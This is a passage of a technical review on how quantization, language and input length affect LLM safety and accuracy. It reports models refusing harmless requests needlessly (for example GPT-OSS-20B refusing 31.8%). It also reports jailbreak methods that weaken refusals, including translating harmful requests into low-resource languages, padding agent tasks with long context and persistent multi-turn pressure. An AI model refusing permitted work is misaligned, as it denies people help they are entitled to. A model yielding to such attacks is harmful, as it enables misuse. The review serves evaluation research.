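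The study's bias tests don't show the same pattern. On multiple-choice questions in English, Spanish, Dutch and Turkish, no 4-bit build's bias score changed by more than 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. On another test, scores changed more in English than in French. Ferrara's QuantiBias covers eight languages, but its prompts differ in content as well as language, so it can't isolate the effect of language either.

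### What counts as a disproportionate loss?

At full precision, Llama answered 83.3% of the English requests safely but only 15.2% of the Korean ones. Because these starting points are so far apart, which language appears to lose the most safety can depend on how the loss is measured. The table shows the loss for the two GPTQ builds, measured in four ways. "The rest" means all answers that weren't safe, and the odds are the number of safe answers divided by the rest.

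| Build and language | Safe answers, % | Points lost | Share of safe answers lost | Rise in the rest | Fall in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, English | 83.3 → 78.7 | 4.6 | 5% | 27% | 26% |
| Llama, Korean | 15.2 → 6.9 | 8.4 | 55% | 10% | 59% |
| Llama, Arabic | 31.9 → 15.3 | 16.5 | 52% | 24% | 61% |
| Qwen, English | 87.1 → 87.0 | 0.1 | 0.1% | 1% | 1% |
| Qwen, Korean | 81.3 → 74.5 | 6.8 | 8% | 36% | 33% |
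| Qwen, Arabic | 81.4 → 72.3 | 9.1 | 11% | 49% | 40% |

For Llama, English has the smallest loss of safety on three of the measures but the largest relative rise in answers that weren't safe. Reporting that these failures rose by 27% in English and 10% in Korean would be correct but very misleading. In Korean, 84.8% of answers already weren't safe, so that share could have risen by at most 18%, even if no safe answers had remained.

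The percentage points lost measure how many more requests out of a hundred will go wrong. They are less suitable for judging whether quantization disturbs the model more in one language than in another. Halving the odds of a safe answer lowers a 50% chance to 33%, a loss of 17 points, but lowers a 95% chance only to 90.5%, so the same disturbance looks almost four times as large in the first case.

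Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, use the odds for this reason. They borrow a model from educational testing, where it separates a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. For model j, prompt i and language L, with p the chance of a safe answer:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = αᵢ [(θⱼ + δⱼL) − (βᵢ + γL + τᵢL)]

Here θ is the model's general safety and δ is its adjustment for the language. The prompt's difficulty in English is β, the added difficulty of the language is γ, and any further difficulty specific to this prompt in this language is τ. The factor α describes how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. The study doesn't cover quantization, but a term for it could be added inside the brackets. "Disproportionate" would then mean that this term is larger in some languages than in others.

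Measured by odds, Korean and Arabic still lost more than English in all six 4-bit builds, so different starting scores don't fully explain their larger losses. Qwen gives the cleaner comparison because its starting scores in Korean and Arabic were within six points of its English score, and all four measures put the languages in the same order.

### Harmful answers and nonsense

Nonsensical answers also count as not safe, and they account for the entire loss of safety in Korean and Arabic when Llama is quantized with GPTQ. The table shows percentages of all answers before and after GPTQ, except in the last column, which excludes nonsensical answers.

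| Build and language | Unsafe | Nonsense | Unsafe, share of sensible answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, English | 16.0 → 19.2 | 0.3 → 1.6 | 16 → 20 |
| Llama, Korean | 26.3 → 20.5 | 58.1 → 72.2 | 63 → 75 |
| Llama, Arabic | 21.4 → 15.2 | 46.0 → 68.8 | 40 → 50 |
| Qwen, English | 12.5 → 12.7 | 0.3 → 0.2 | 13 → 13 |
| Qwen, Korean | 10.5 → 13.7 | 7.9 → 11.5 | 11 → 15 |
| Qwen, Arabic | 11.3 → 14.4 | 7.2 → 13.2 | 12 → 17 |

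After quantization, Llama gives fewer harmful answers to harmful requests in Arabic, because it fails to produce a sensible answer more than two-thirds of the time. Among the sensible answers, the harmful share rose by about 10 percentage points in Arabic and 12 in Korean. This is weak evidence that the model refuses less, because the requests that still got sensible answers may not be representative of the full set. With AWQ, the harmful share of sensible answers rose in Korean but fell in Arabic, from 40% to 31%.

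This GPTQ build's scores in English are also odd. On SafetyBench, the multiple-choice test of safety knowledge, its score fell from 76.5% to 34.7%, but on bias questions it fell only from 78.8% to 76.6%. The build can still read and write English, since its general answers beat those of an older reference model 65.8% of the time, compared with 66.8% at full precision. Al Hakim and colleagues took the SafetyBench answers from the probabilities of the options but the bias answers from the model's written text, which may explain why only the SafetyBench score fell so far. Whatever the reason, this build is too odd for its losses of 8 and 17 points to be the main evidence for a language effect.

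Qwen's GPTQ build does not have this problem, as its SafetyBench score fell by only 2.3 points. Its rate of harmful answers rose by 3.2 points in Korean and 3.1 in Arabic, compared with 0.2 in English. For Korean and Arabic, that is about ten more harmful answers per 315 requests. Harmful answers replaced nearly half of the lost safe answers in Korean and a third in Arabic, and nonsense replaced the rest.

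Averaged over all six 4-bit builds, unsafe answers rose by 0.5 points in English and 0.7 in Korean, and fell by 2.0 in Arabic. These figures would suggest that language makes no difference, but the two Llama builds dominate them. In the four Gemma and Qwen builds, unsafe answers rose by 3.5 points in Korean and 1.1 in Arabic and fell by 0.4 in English. Korean did worse than English in all four and Arabic in three. (The study lists identical standard deviations for safe and unsafe answers in every row, which is arithmetically impossible in some of them, so it is unclear how much chance affects the unsafe figures.)

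The evidence therefore suggests that quantization causes a modest extra loss of refusals outside English, at least in Korean, when the model can hold a conversation in the language. When it can barely do so, quantization mostly makes its already poor answers worse.

A safety test's result can depend heavily on how it scores nonsensical answers. Gemma with SmoothQuant gave invalid answers to 99.8% of the English MultiJail requests. On two other English lists of harmful requests, the same quantized model had an attack success rate of 100%, presumably because the classifiers for those lists had only two labels, harmful and harmless.

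### When a low attack rate means incompetence

Researchers noticed weaker safety in languages other than English before anyone connected it to quantization. *The Language Barrier* (2024) reported that GPT-4 gave both harmful and irrelevant answers more often when malicious requests were in low-resource languages. Harmful answers raise the attack success rate but irrelevant ones lower it, so a model can have a low rate even if it refuses very little.

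The second effect is strongest in small models, which are the ones people most often run on their own devices. For *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) translated 70 harmful questions into six languages and gave them to models with up to 5 billion weights. Models that officially support only English tended to give fewer harmful answers in Bengali and Swahili than in Chinese and Italian. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a "capability deficit", meaning that the attack fails because the model can't write coherent text in the language.

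*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) measured how often this happens. It gave harmful requests to models that could call a tool, such as a search, and examined the replies in which they didn't call one. Across ten models and seven languages, only 2.0% of those replies were harmful. But in the models with 3 to 14 billion weights, only 65.5% of the replies in Lao and 54.1% in Haitian Creole were refusals, and many of the others came from models that couldn't understand the request or answer in its language. The two models with 27 to 31 billion weights refused in more than 96% of such replies.

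Quantizing a small model could therefore lower its attack success rate in Lao by making it worse at Lao. In a test that counts only harmful answers, this would look like an improvement in safety.

### The gap that exists before quantization

At full precision, Llama's share of safe answers was already 68 percentage points lower in Korean than in English, about eight times the further drop from GPTQ. In Arabic it was 51 points lower, three times the drop from GPTQ. Nonsensical answers again account for much of these gaps. Unsafe answers were 10 points more common in Korean than in English and 5 points more common in Arabic.

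Gemma had the more serious gap. Its Korean answers were coherent, but it gave harmful ones to 40.8% of the requests, compared with 6.9% in English. Quantization added 4 to 6 points to that. At full precision, Qwen gave harmful answers slightly less often in Korean and Arabic than in English, but after GPTQ quantization it gave them more often. Comparing the languages only before quantization would have missed this change.

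The same models show different gaps on other prompts. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) used 572 harmful, machine-translated requests per language, without random sampling. Llama-3.1-8B refused 92.7% of them in English, 79.7% in Arabic and 50.5% in Korean. Its Arabic gap is 13 points here, compared with 51 points in the MultiJail test. Qwen-2.5-7B refused 89.5% in English, 82.5% in Arabic and 77.3% in Korean.

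Aziz and colleagues class Korean and Arabic as medium-resource languages, so these are not the hardest cases. Across three models and 23 languages, the average refusal rate for harmful requests was 87.9% in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource ones and 43.9% in the six low-resource ones, which include Swahili, Amharic and Khmer. Refusals of harmless requests stayed low overall and were slightly higher in the low-resource group, so the models weren't simply refusing less of everything. In Yoruba, however, Qwen refused 43.5% of harmful requests and 39.8% of harmless ones, so its refusals barely depended on whether the request was harmful. The figures count only refusals, so some of the other responses may be nonsense rather than harmful answers.

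Newer and larger models vary so much that no single gap describes them. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) turned 200 harmful English requests into templates and translated them into up to 60 languages. They filled the templates with either harmful terms or harmless ones, using the harmless versions to measure needless refusals. The table gives attack success rates and, in the last column, the share of harmless requests refused.

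| Model | English originals | Translated versions | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 31.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 3.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 7.7% |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 5.3% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 4.6% |

Olmo answered none of the English requests and about one in seven of the translated ones, while Llama did worse in English. The results also depend on the prompts. On a second set of 500 requests, the attack success rate against Gemma rose from 0.8% to 3.2% after translation. The translated versions also use new harmful terms, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language. GPT-OSS gets its near-perfect scores partly by refusing many requests, although human raters found that only about two-thirds of the supposedly harmless requests were harmless.

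Refusing too many safe prompts can also be the main problem outside English. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) compared two models in 12 languages. One model's refusals of unsafe prompts stayed largely stable across languages, but its refusals of safe prompts rose from 6.4% in English to between 13.0% and 23.7% in the other languages. The other model refused too few unsafe prompts, so a single score combining both kinds of error would have hidden the difference between the models.

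Commercial models don't follow one pattern either. Zhang and colleagues gave the MultiJail requests to 16 models from five companies at up to four sampling settings each, for 61 configurations in all. English was the least safe language in 22 of them, most of which were versions of xAI's Grok. Grok gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of the English requests and 12.3% of the Bengali ones. Poor comprehension doesn't explain the difference. The researchers checked Grok's answers in English and three low-resource languages and found that it had failed to understand only 2.2% of the time on average. Correcting for this changed the rates by less than one percentage point.

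They also found faults in MultiJail. Native speakers rated 945 of its translations into Chinese, Thai and Bengali and judged 40 poor or unintelligible. One turned a request to hot-wire a car into a request to warm it up. A judge model rated 45 of the 315 English requests as harmless or mostly harmless as worded, including a question about how to stop criminals from using one's credit card. Such faults can distort a comparison between English and Korean, but they matter less when comparing a model's Korean answers at 16 bits and at 4 bits, because both versions receive the same flawed request.

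### Why refusals might be easier to lose

Near-ties may again be part of the explanation, since two findings suggest that narrow refusals are more common outside English.

The first comes from Aziz and colleagues, who looked inside the model for the signal that a request is harmful. They averaged the activations for harmful prompts in ten high-resource languages and subtracted the average for harmless ones. The difference is a direction, v, and a prompt's harmfulness score is the dot product of its activations with v. Removing this direction from the activations cut refusals in high-resource languages to nearly zero in Qwen and to below 15% in Llama and Gemma, so the models rely on it to refuse.

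In low-resource languages, the models often detected that a request was harmful but didn't refuse it. The score still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones well, but harmful prompts scored lower, so fewer reached the level at which the model refuses. Adding more of v to the activations restored many of the refusals.

Aziz and colleagues used this to build a repair that needs no retraining. A small classifier uses the activations to predict whether a prompt is harmful, and the program then adds or removes the direction accordingly. With 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in each language, the refusal rate in the six low-resource languages rose from 43.9% to 67.2% for harmful requests and rose from 9.9% to 12.7% for harmless ones.

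The second finding is that the commercial models gave a mix of safe and unsafe answers to the same request more often in low-resource languages than in English. Zhang and colleagues had each configuration answer every request ten times.

Kadadekar left open whether quantization weakens the signal along the refusal direction, though it barely changes the direction itself. If it does weaken the signal, the already weak signal in Swahili would fall below the level needed for refusal sooner than the strong one in English. Measuring one model's harmfulness scores at 16 and 4 bits in several languages would settle this, and would require only prompts and activations, not a judge model.

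### Protecting the weights that matter for safety

Al Hakim and colleagues propose a repair that leaves some weights unrounded. To find out which ones, they measure how sensitive the model's loss (its error on a given text) is to each weight θ. The sensitivity I(θ) is the squared gradient of the loss with respect to the weight, averaged over 128 examples. They calculate it once on harmful requests from AdvBench and once on ordinary instructions, and combine the two:

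Safety score(θ) = I_safe(θ) − β · I_general(θ)

A weight scores high if it matters more for safety than for general ability, and β sets how much its importance for general ability lowers the score. The method calculates a similar score for fairness from stereotyped and ordinary sentences. It then adds the two scores, keeps the top 60% of the weights at 16 bits and quantizes the other 40% to 4 bits with AWQ.

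The repaired model keeps 60% of its weights at 16 bits and the rest at 4, an average of 11.2 bits per weight (0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4). With 8 billion weights, it takes about 11 GB, compared with 4 GB at 4 bits and 8 GB at 8 bits, so the fair comparison is with an 8-bit build. Llama's FP8 build is smaller than the repaired model, and its share of safe answers fell by only 0.6 points in Korean and 1.5 in Arabic.

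The reported gains are also too large for the explanation offered. Repaired Llama gave safe answers 66.1% of the time in Korean and 89.1% in Arabic, compared with 15.2% and 31.9% for the full-precision original. A build that keeps some original weights and rounds the others should at best match the original. Nearly half of the original's Arabic answers were nonsense, but at most 11% of the repaired build's could have been, and nothing in the procedure would improve a model's Arabic. The repaired build may answer with a standard refusal or in English, or the researchers may have run it with different settings. They report only the share of safe answers for the repaired builds. The share of nonsense answers and results on harmless Arabic requests would help to narrow down the cause. The repaired build doesn't seem to refuse everything in English, since its general answers beat the reference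 model's 74.4% of the time, more often than the original's did.

The gains in the other two models are smaller (4 to 9 points above full precision in Korean and Arabic), but they raise the same question.

Protecting a smaller share of the weights would make the method more practical. Keeping 20% of them at 16 bits gives an average of 6.4 bits per weight, and at that setting Llama's attack success rate on two English lists was still 1 to 3 points below its full-precision rate. But AWQ alone had barely changed Llama's results on those lists, and the tests of smaller shares didn't include Korean or Arabic. The researchers also applied the repair to Qwen's GPTQ build, which has the clearest losses in both languages, but again tested it only in English.

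Training a model to refuse in more languages directly addresses the larger gap. Neuwinger and colleagues retrained Llama-3.1-8B on refusals and helpful answers in 44 languages, then on pairs of better and worse answers. Its attack success rate across languages fell from 15.9% to 2.0%, while refusals of harmless requests rose only from 4.5% to 5.3%. Across the models they retrained, languages missing from the training data improved almost as much as the others. However, Llama's score on GSM8K, a math benchmark, dropped from 84.0% to 68.5%. It is an open question whether the retrained model would still refuse as reliably after 4-bit rounding, and a developer could check by running the same prompts through the quantized build.

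## Do quantized models lose more accuracy as inputs grow longer?

People give language models contracts, novels and whole codebases, and many models now accept 128,000 tokens or more. Quantization frees memory for such inputs, but most tests of quantized models use short ones, rarely above 2,000 tokens. The main study of longer inputs is *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues, 2025). Neither this study nor the later ones on the same question measured refusals or any other safety behaviour, so the losses they report show that a model has become worse at using long inputs, but not that it has become more willing to help with harmful requests.

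### Finding a needle in a haystack

Mekala and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 with 8 and 70 billion weights and Qwen 2.5 with 7, 32 and 72 billion. They ran each model at full precision and in five quantized versions: FP8 and GPTQ at 8 bits, and AWQ, GPTQ and NF4 at 4 bits. They tested all 30 combinations on the same 9,700 or so examples, without random sampling.

Nine-tenths of the examples are needle-in-a-haystack tasks. The tester hides a short fact, such as a number attached to a keyword, in a long stretch of irrelevant text and asks the model for it. The tester can change the length of the text without changing the question, which makes the task convenient for studying the effect of length. Mekala and colleagues used inputs of 8K, 64K and 128K tokens.

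The English test, RULER, supplied 900 examples. In some, the model must find the value attached to one key among many decoys. In others, it does the same with 32-character codes as values, or must find several values attached to one key. The other 7,800 examples come from ONERULER, which covers 26 languages. Half of these contain one needle (the item to be found), and the rest contain only decoys, so the right answer is that the needle isn't there.

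A third test, NoCha, is closer to real reading. The model gets a whole book and two nearly identical claims about it, one true and one false, and earns credit only if it judges both correctly. The study also included two tests in which the model writes long answers to short prompts.

### Four-bit losses grow with length

Across all five tests, the two 8-bit methods lost an average of 0.2 and 0.8 percentage points of accuracy, though the study is inconsistent about which figure belongs to FP8. At 4 bits, AWQ lost 1.8 points, GPTQ 2.7 and NF4 6.9.

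For RULER and ONERULER, these averages include only inputs of 64K and 128K tokens. Mekala and colleagues also compared the three lengths separately. On RULER at 8K tokens, every method came close to full precision. At 128K, the 8-bit methods were still within 5 points of full precision, but the average loss at 4 bits was as high as 23 points.

Part of that growth in accuracy loss would appear even if quantization disturbed the model equally at every length. The original models answer almost every question correctly at 8K tokens but far fewer at 128K, and the same disturbance lowers accuracy by more points when a model starts nearer 50%. Models normally lose accuracy as inputs grow longer. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models at 32K and 128K tokens and found a median loss of 10.4 points, with Llama 3.1 70B losing 27.7.

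The table shows how quantization changed the odds of a right answer, calculated from Mekala and colleagues' regressions. Comparing odds adjusts for the different starting points, as it did for refusals in Korean and Arabic. The table omits RULER at 8K because the unquantized models made so few errors there that a few answers would determine the result.

| Method | RULER, 64K | RULER, 128K | ONERULER, 8K | ONERULER, 64K | ONERULER, 128K |
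|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTQ, 8-bit | −1% | −6% | −12% | −5% | +6% |
| FP8 | −5% | −20% | +11% | −3% | 0% |
| AWQ, 4-bit | −6% | −27% | +1% | −9% | −16% |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | −29% | −44% | −8% | −24% | −17% |
| NF4, 4-bit | −50% | −68% | −39% | −55% | −53% |

The 4-bit losses grow with input length, though less consistently than they appear to when measured in percentage points. On RULER, all three 4-bit methods did worse at 128K than at 64K. On ONERULER, GPTQ and NF4 got worse between 8K and 64K and then levelled off. NF4 had already lost a good deal of accuracy by 8K, which means long inputs can't be the only cause of its losses.

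NoCha provides little evidence on this question. No quantized version differed significantly from full precision, but the original models scored only around 30% when guessing would give 25%, so they had almost no accuracy above chance to lose.

### One build behind most of an average

With NF4, Llama 3.1 70B lost 59 points on ONERULER at the two longer lengths, while Qwen 2.5 72B gained 0.6. The average NF4 loss on that test across the five models, weighted by the number of languages in each group, is about 13 points, and Llama 70B accounts for almost 12 of them. The other four models lost about 1 point on average.

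The Llama build lost 59 points, so it scored at most 41%, which is less than the 50% a program would get by always replying that the needle was missing.

Length is a poor explanation for this collapse. On RULER, at the same two lengths, the same build seems to have lost only about 3 points, judging by the average and the other models' losses. It also did badly on short prompts. When Mekala and colleagues asked for biographies, 52% of its answers contained no checkable claim, compared with 29% at full precision. This model in this format had a more general problem, perhaps in how it followed instructions or phrased its answers.

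Different models lost accuracy on RULER. With NF4, Llama 8B lost 30.7 points, Qwen 7B lost 29.7 and Qwen 32B lost 15.7, yet on ONERULER Llama 8B did better with NF4 than with any other method. Larger models generally lost less on RULER, but Qwen 72B still lost 10.3 points with 4-bit GPTQ. *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (2026) found similar variation across 76 quantized configurations on ordinary tests, where the damage depended on model size, method and task as well as bit width.

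The good 8-bit results also depend on how the model was quantized. The default 8-bit GPTQ recipe noticeably reduced Llama 70B's accuracy, so Mekala and colleagues made a new build with an extra step, SmoothQuant, which restored it. A downloaded 8-bit model may not have had that step. In *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026), the same model's accuracy fell from 95.3% to 65.1% at 8 bits but only to 92.1% at 4 bits.

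### Other languages at long lengths

Mekala and colleagues conclude that quantization harms long-input retrieval more in languages other than English. At 64K and 128K tokens, the 4-bit methods lost between 2.1 and 4.6 points in English. NF4 lost 14 points in the other high-resource languages and 8.4 in the low-resource ones (Hindi, Sesotho, Swahili and Tamil). We would expect the low-resource languages to lose more if scarce training text made a language more vulnerable to quantization.

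They also found no consistent extra loss for non-Latin scripts, in contrast to Marchisio and colleagues' results on other tasks. GPTQ at 4 bits did slightly worse in non-Latin scripts, and NF4 did worse in Latin ones.

The case for an English advantage looks weaker in odds. These figures come from the study's regression over all three lengths.

| Method | English | Other high-resource languages | Low-resource languages |
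|---|---|---|---|
| AWQ, 4-bit | −16% | −7% | −16% |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | −15% | −18% | −14% |
| NF4, 4-bit | −24% | −53% | −32% |

Models quantized with AWQ and GPTQ lost about as much accuracy in English as in the other languages. Mekala and colleagues report that the losses were statistically significant only in the other languages. But English is just one of the 26 languages tested, so its estimates are much less precise, and a loss of the same size can be significant in the pooled languages but not in English.

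Only NF4 shows a large gap, and Llama 70B accounts for most of NF4's loss. Llama 70B's collapse may also explain the odd order of the language groups, because a model that collapses loses most where it did well before. The original models did much better in the high-resource languages. Repeating the analysis without Llama 70B would show whether any language effect remains.

### How an average hid the drop at 128K

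Red Hat, a software company, had earlier reached a more reassuring conclusion in *How well do quantized models handle long-context tasks?* It ran nearly 200,000 evaluations of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B on RULER, at six lengths from 4K to 128K tokens, in two 8-bit formats and one 4-bit format. (The article is dated February 2024, which must be a mistake, because Llama 3.1 came out that July.) Up to 64K, the quantized models kept over 99% of the unquantized models' accuracy. Averaged over all six lengths, the 8B model kept 99.2% and the 70B model 98.6%.

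But at 128K, the 4-bit builds kept only 85% and 88%. Each model has 18 results, from three formats at six lengths. If 17 of them were 100% and one was 85%, the average would be 99.2%, which is the figure for the 8B model. A reader who saw only that average couldn't tell that the longest inputs were a problem.

Red Hat reported the drop but warned that comparisons at 128K are noisy because even the original models scored below 65 there. Noise is an unlikely explanation, because the 8-bit formats kept over 99.5% of the original scores at the same length and the 4-bit builds of both models fell by similar amounts. If the 200,000 evaluations were spread evenly over the 48 combinations of model, precision and length, each score would rest on about 4,000 answers and have a standard error below one point. The 8B model's drop is several times that, unless the original's score was very low. Red Hat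 also argues that nobody should use these models at 128K. That is reasonable advice, but people who see "128K" in a model's description may not follow it.

Averaging over tasks can also hide a loss. Mekala and colleagues and Red Hat probably tested the same 4-bit GPTQ build of Llama 8B, since both took it from the same collection. Red Hat found almost no loss at 64K and a loss of less than 10 points at 128K, while Mekala and colleagues found an average loss of 21.2 points over those two lengths. Red Hat's score combined retrieval with question-answering, tracing chains of references and aggregation, while Mekala and colleagues used only three retrieval tasks.

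### Is position encoding the cause?

Mekala and colleagues suggest that rounding errors in the model's position encoding may build up over long inputs and cause the losses, but they did not test this.

Most current models encode position with RoPE (rotary position embedding). When one token looks for information in another, the model compares a query vector q from the first with a key vector k from the second. RoPE splits each vector into pairs of numbers and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. For tokens at positions m and n, the attention score is then

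score = qᵀ R(n − m) k

where R is the rotation. Only the distance n − m matters, so moving the whole text 16 places along should change nothing.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Precision Meets Position*, shifted the token positions in texts given to Llama-2-7B and compared the attention before and after. The attention changed with BF16, a 16-bit number format, but not with 32-bit numbers. Most of the change came from the first token, and the change grew as they lengthened the text from 64 to 8,192 tokens.

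This doesn't by itself explain Mekala and colleagues' results, however. Wang and colleagues studied rounding in BF16, the format of the unquantized baseline models. Those models have this error too, so it could make a 4-bit build worse than its original only by interacting with the rounding of the weights. A direct test would be to run the original and the NF4 build with attention computed in 32 bits. If the explanation is right, the gap between them at 128K should shrink.

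The closest later work is *Rethinking RoPE Scaling in Quantized LLM* (Qiao, Xu and colleagues, 2025), which studied methods such as YaRN that slow some of RoPE's rotations so that a model can read texts longer than those it was trained on. When YaRN was used to extend Llama-2-7B's input limit by up to eight times, the full-precision model's perplexity on government reports stayed stable, while the quantized versions deteriorated sharply. In a control without the extension, described in the companion paper *Q-ROAR* (2025), the quantized versions deteriorated only slightly. Rescaling the weights that produce queries and keys, separately for fast and slow rotations, cut the quantized model's perplexity on long texts by more than 14%.

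Position encoding and weight rounding can interact. Mekala and colleagues used YaRN, which modifies position encoding, for the Qwen models above 32K tokens, so it may have contributed to Qwen's losses. But Llama, which didn't need YaRN, had the largest losses on both needle tests.

Qiao and colleagues' mathematics also gives no reason to expect errors to grow with distance alone. If rounding the weights changes a query q by e and a key k by f, the error in the attention score is at most ‖e‖‖k‖ + ‖f‖‖q‖ + ‖e‖‖f‖. Rotating a vector doesn't change its length, so this limit is the same for neighbouring tokens and for tokens 100,000 places apart.

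### More rivals for the same needle

Quantization can do more harm on a longer input even if the error in each score stays the same, because the needle shares attention with more tokens. Attention turns scores into weights by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. Suppose the needle scores 12 and every other token scores 0. Among 8,000 other tokens, the needle gets e¹² / (e¹² + 8,000), or 95% of the attention. If rounding lowers its score to 11, its share falls to 88%. Among 128,000 other tokens, the same error lowers its share from 56% to 32%.

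Real models are more complicated than this, but NVIDIA's report on two of its models, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), gives a similar explanation. On long inputs, quantization reduced performance by 2.65 to 3.6 points on tasks with nearly identical candidates and caused no measurable loss on the others. Such candidates have similar scores, so a small error can rank the wrong one first, just as it can change which of two nearly tied answers the model picks.

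*Mix-Quant* (2026) gives a reason why quantized models might lose only a little more accuracy on longer inputs. In a 128K-token input, about 3% of the tokens received 95.8% of the attention on average. Errors on the other tokens have little effect on the output, so the total error need not grow in proportion to the input's length.

Competition from close rivals doesn't fully explain Mekala and colleagues' results either. NF4 lowered the odds of a right answer by 61% on the easiest of the three RULER tasks and by 46% and 36% on the harder two. If competition were the only cause, we would expect the odds to fall at least as much on the harder tasks as on the easiest.

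### Newer models

No study from 2026 seems to have repeated the full design on newer models, but several have tested parts of it. The most encouraging result comes from *Why Gated DeltaNet Survives 4-Bit Quantization* (Kozyrev and Maiboroda, 2026). Kozyrev and Maiboroda rounded both weights and activations to 4 bits in all 496 linear layers of Qwen3.8-27B. The quantized model found every needle at 32K and 64K tokens, as the original did. Its extra prediction error, compared with the original, also shrank from 0.081 nats per token in the first half of a 32K-token text to 0.011 in the second.

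The model's design helps explain this. Only 16 of its 64 layers use ordinary attention. The other 48 keep a running summary of fixed size, and each new token overwrites part of it, including part of the accumulated error. The summary's error was 13.0% after 256 tokens and 12.3% after 32,768. Kozyrev and Maiboroda distribute the build themselves. A perfect score also can't show how close a model is to failing, so harder retrieval tasks at 128K would be a better test.

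They also found that, in one build, a software mismatch had corrupted the layers that control forgetting. That build scored 80.8% instead of 86.7% on competition mathematics, yet its perplexity at 32K tokens was better than the original's. Long-text perplexity, which is also Qiao and colleagues' main measure, can therefore improve while a model gets worse.

Running summaries don't prevent accuracy loss on long inputs in every model. *LinQuant* (2026) tested Nemotron-H, which also mixes the two kinds of layer, and found that the quantized model fell further behind the 16-bit version as inputs grew, up to the model's limit of 8,192 tokens. Retrieval suffered most when the model had to tell several keys apart, as in NVIDIA's tests.

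Keeping selected weights at 8 bits seems to help. In *AlignQuant* (2026), a mixed-precision build of Qwen3-4B scored 24.95 on long-document questions at 16K tokens and 24.74 at 64K, where it matched full precision. The Ministral-3-8B build fell from 59.44 to 56.18, but the full-precision model fell by about as much, from 58.47 to 55.09. The larger Qwen3-14B depended more on the extra precision at 64K. All these tests concern rounding in the weights and activations. Compressing the KV cache causes a separate loss, and *D-Quant* (2026) reports that this loss also tends to grow with length.

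Developers still don't routinely test quantized models at the input lengths they advertise. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that 4-bit versions of its models with 375 and 32 billion weights lost 0.6 and 1.1 points on short tests, and states that these tests don't establish accuracy at the longest inputs the models accept. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes calibrating a 4-bit build on 1,000 records of an AI agent at work, each 32,768 tokens long, and comparing its predictions with the original model's on 64 more. Those records are a quarter as long as the inputs on which Mekala and colleagues measured the 23-point loss.

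## Do refusals weaken as inputs grow, and does compressing the KV cache add to it?

A long input could weaken refusals in two ways. A model may be less likely to refuse a harmful request when a lot of other text surrounds it, whatever precision the model runs at. The KV cache also grows with the input, so quantizing it saves the most memory when inputs are long, but the rounding errors may make the model refuse less often.

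### Padding an agent's instructions

In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested whether refusals weaken as inputs grow in agents, which are models that carry out tasks by calling tools. They took the 44 public tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark with simulated tools such as a web search, and used the easiest version of each, which gives step-by-step instructions and a hint about which tool to call first. They then added up to 200,000 tokens of padding. They used a judge model to detect refusals and a rubric to score how much of each task the agent completed.

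With random tokens placed after the task, refusal rates rose for some models and fell for others. GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of harmful tasks without padding and about 40% with 200,000 tokens. Grok 4 Fast started at about 80% and fell to about 10% according to the study's summary, but to half the starting rate according to its results. GPT-5's refusal rate stayed very high throughout. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less often up to 50,000 tokens, then more often near its limit of 128,000.

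These shifts are weak evidence about safety by themselves, because the agents were also losing the ability to complete any task. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of its new refusals. Grok began refusing less after about 5,000 tokens, but its score on harmful tasks stayed near the unpadded level until its ability collapsed. At 200,000 tokens its score on harmless tasks was zero, so by then it could no longer complete the harmful ones either. Only DeepSeek completed more of the harmful tasks with padding, up to 50,000 tokens.

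Random tokens are also an unrealistic input. GPT-4.1-nano did better when the padding was coherent text and worst when it was other task descriptions. Both it and Grok kept their abilities longer when the padding came before the task. Each of the 44 tasks accounts for 2.3 percentage points, so small changes mean little. The researchers reached the models through commercial services, which may add their own safety filters. These services also don't always disclose the precision they use, so treating the models as unquantized is an assumption.

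### Persistent users

Refusals fell more consistently in long conversations. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) had a second copy of each model play a user who kept pursuing one harmful aim, related to either specialized medical advice or building weapons. Llama Guard 4, a guard model, labelled every reply, and the table shows the percentage it labelled safe.

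| Model and aim | First reply | Sixth reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90 | 46 | 28 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100 | 55 | 38 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100 | 43 | 22 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100 | 61 | 44 |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85 | 38 | 15 |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 100 | 52 | 36 |

At least two-thirds of each drop came within the first six replies, when the conversation was still short. This suggests that repeated requests contribute more to the drops than length does. By the sixth reply the user has asked repeatedly, and the model may already have complied once and be continuing the pattern.

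The simulated user's messages generally became safer as the conversation went on, while the replies got worse, so increasingly blatant requests can't fully explain the decline. But Salmani and Lewis say this doesn't show that accumulated context is the sole cause, because a message that the guard model labels safe can still pursue the harmful aim indirectly. The study covered only two aims, so it can't show how common the decline is.

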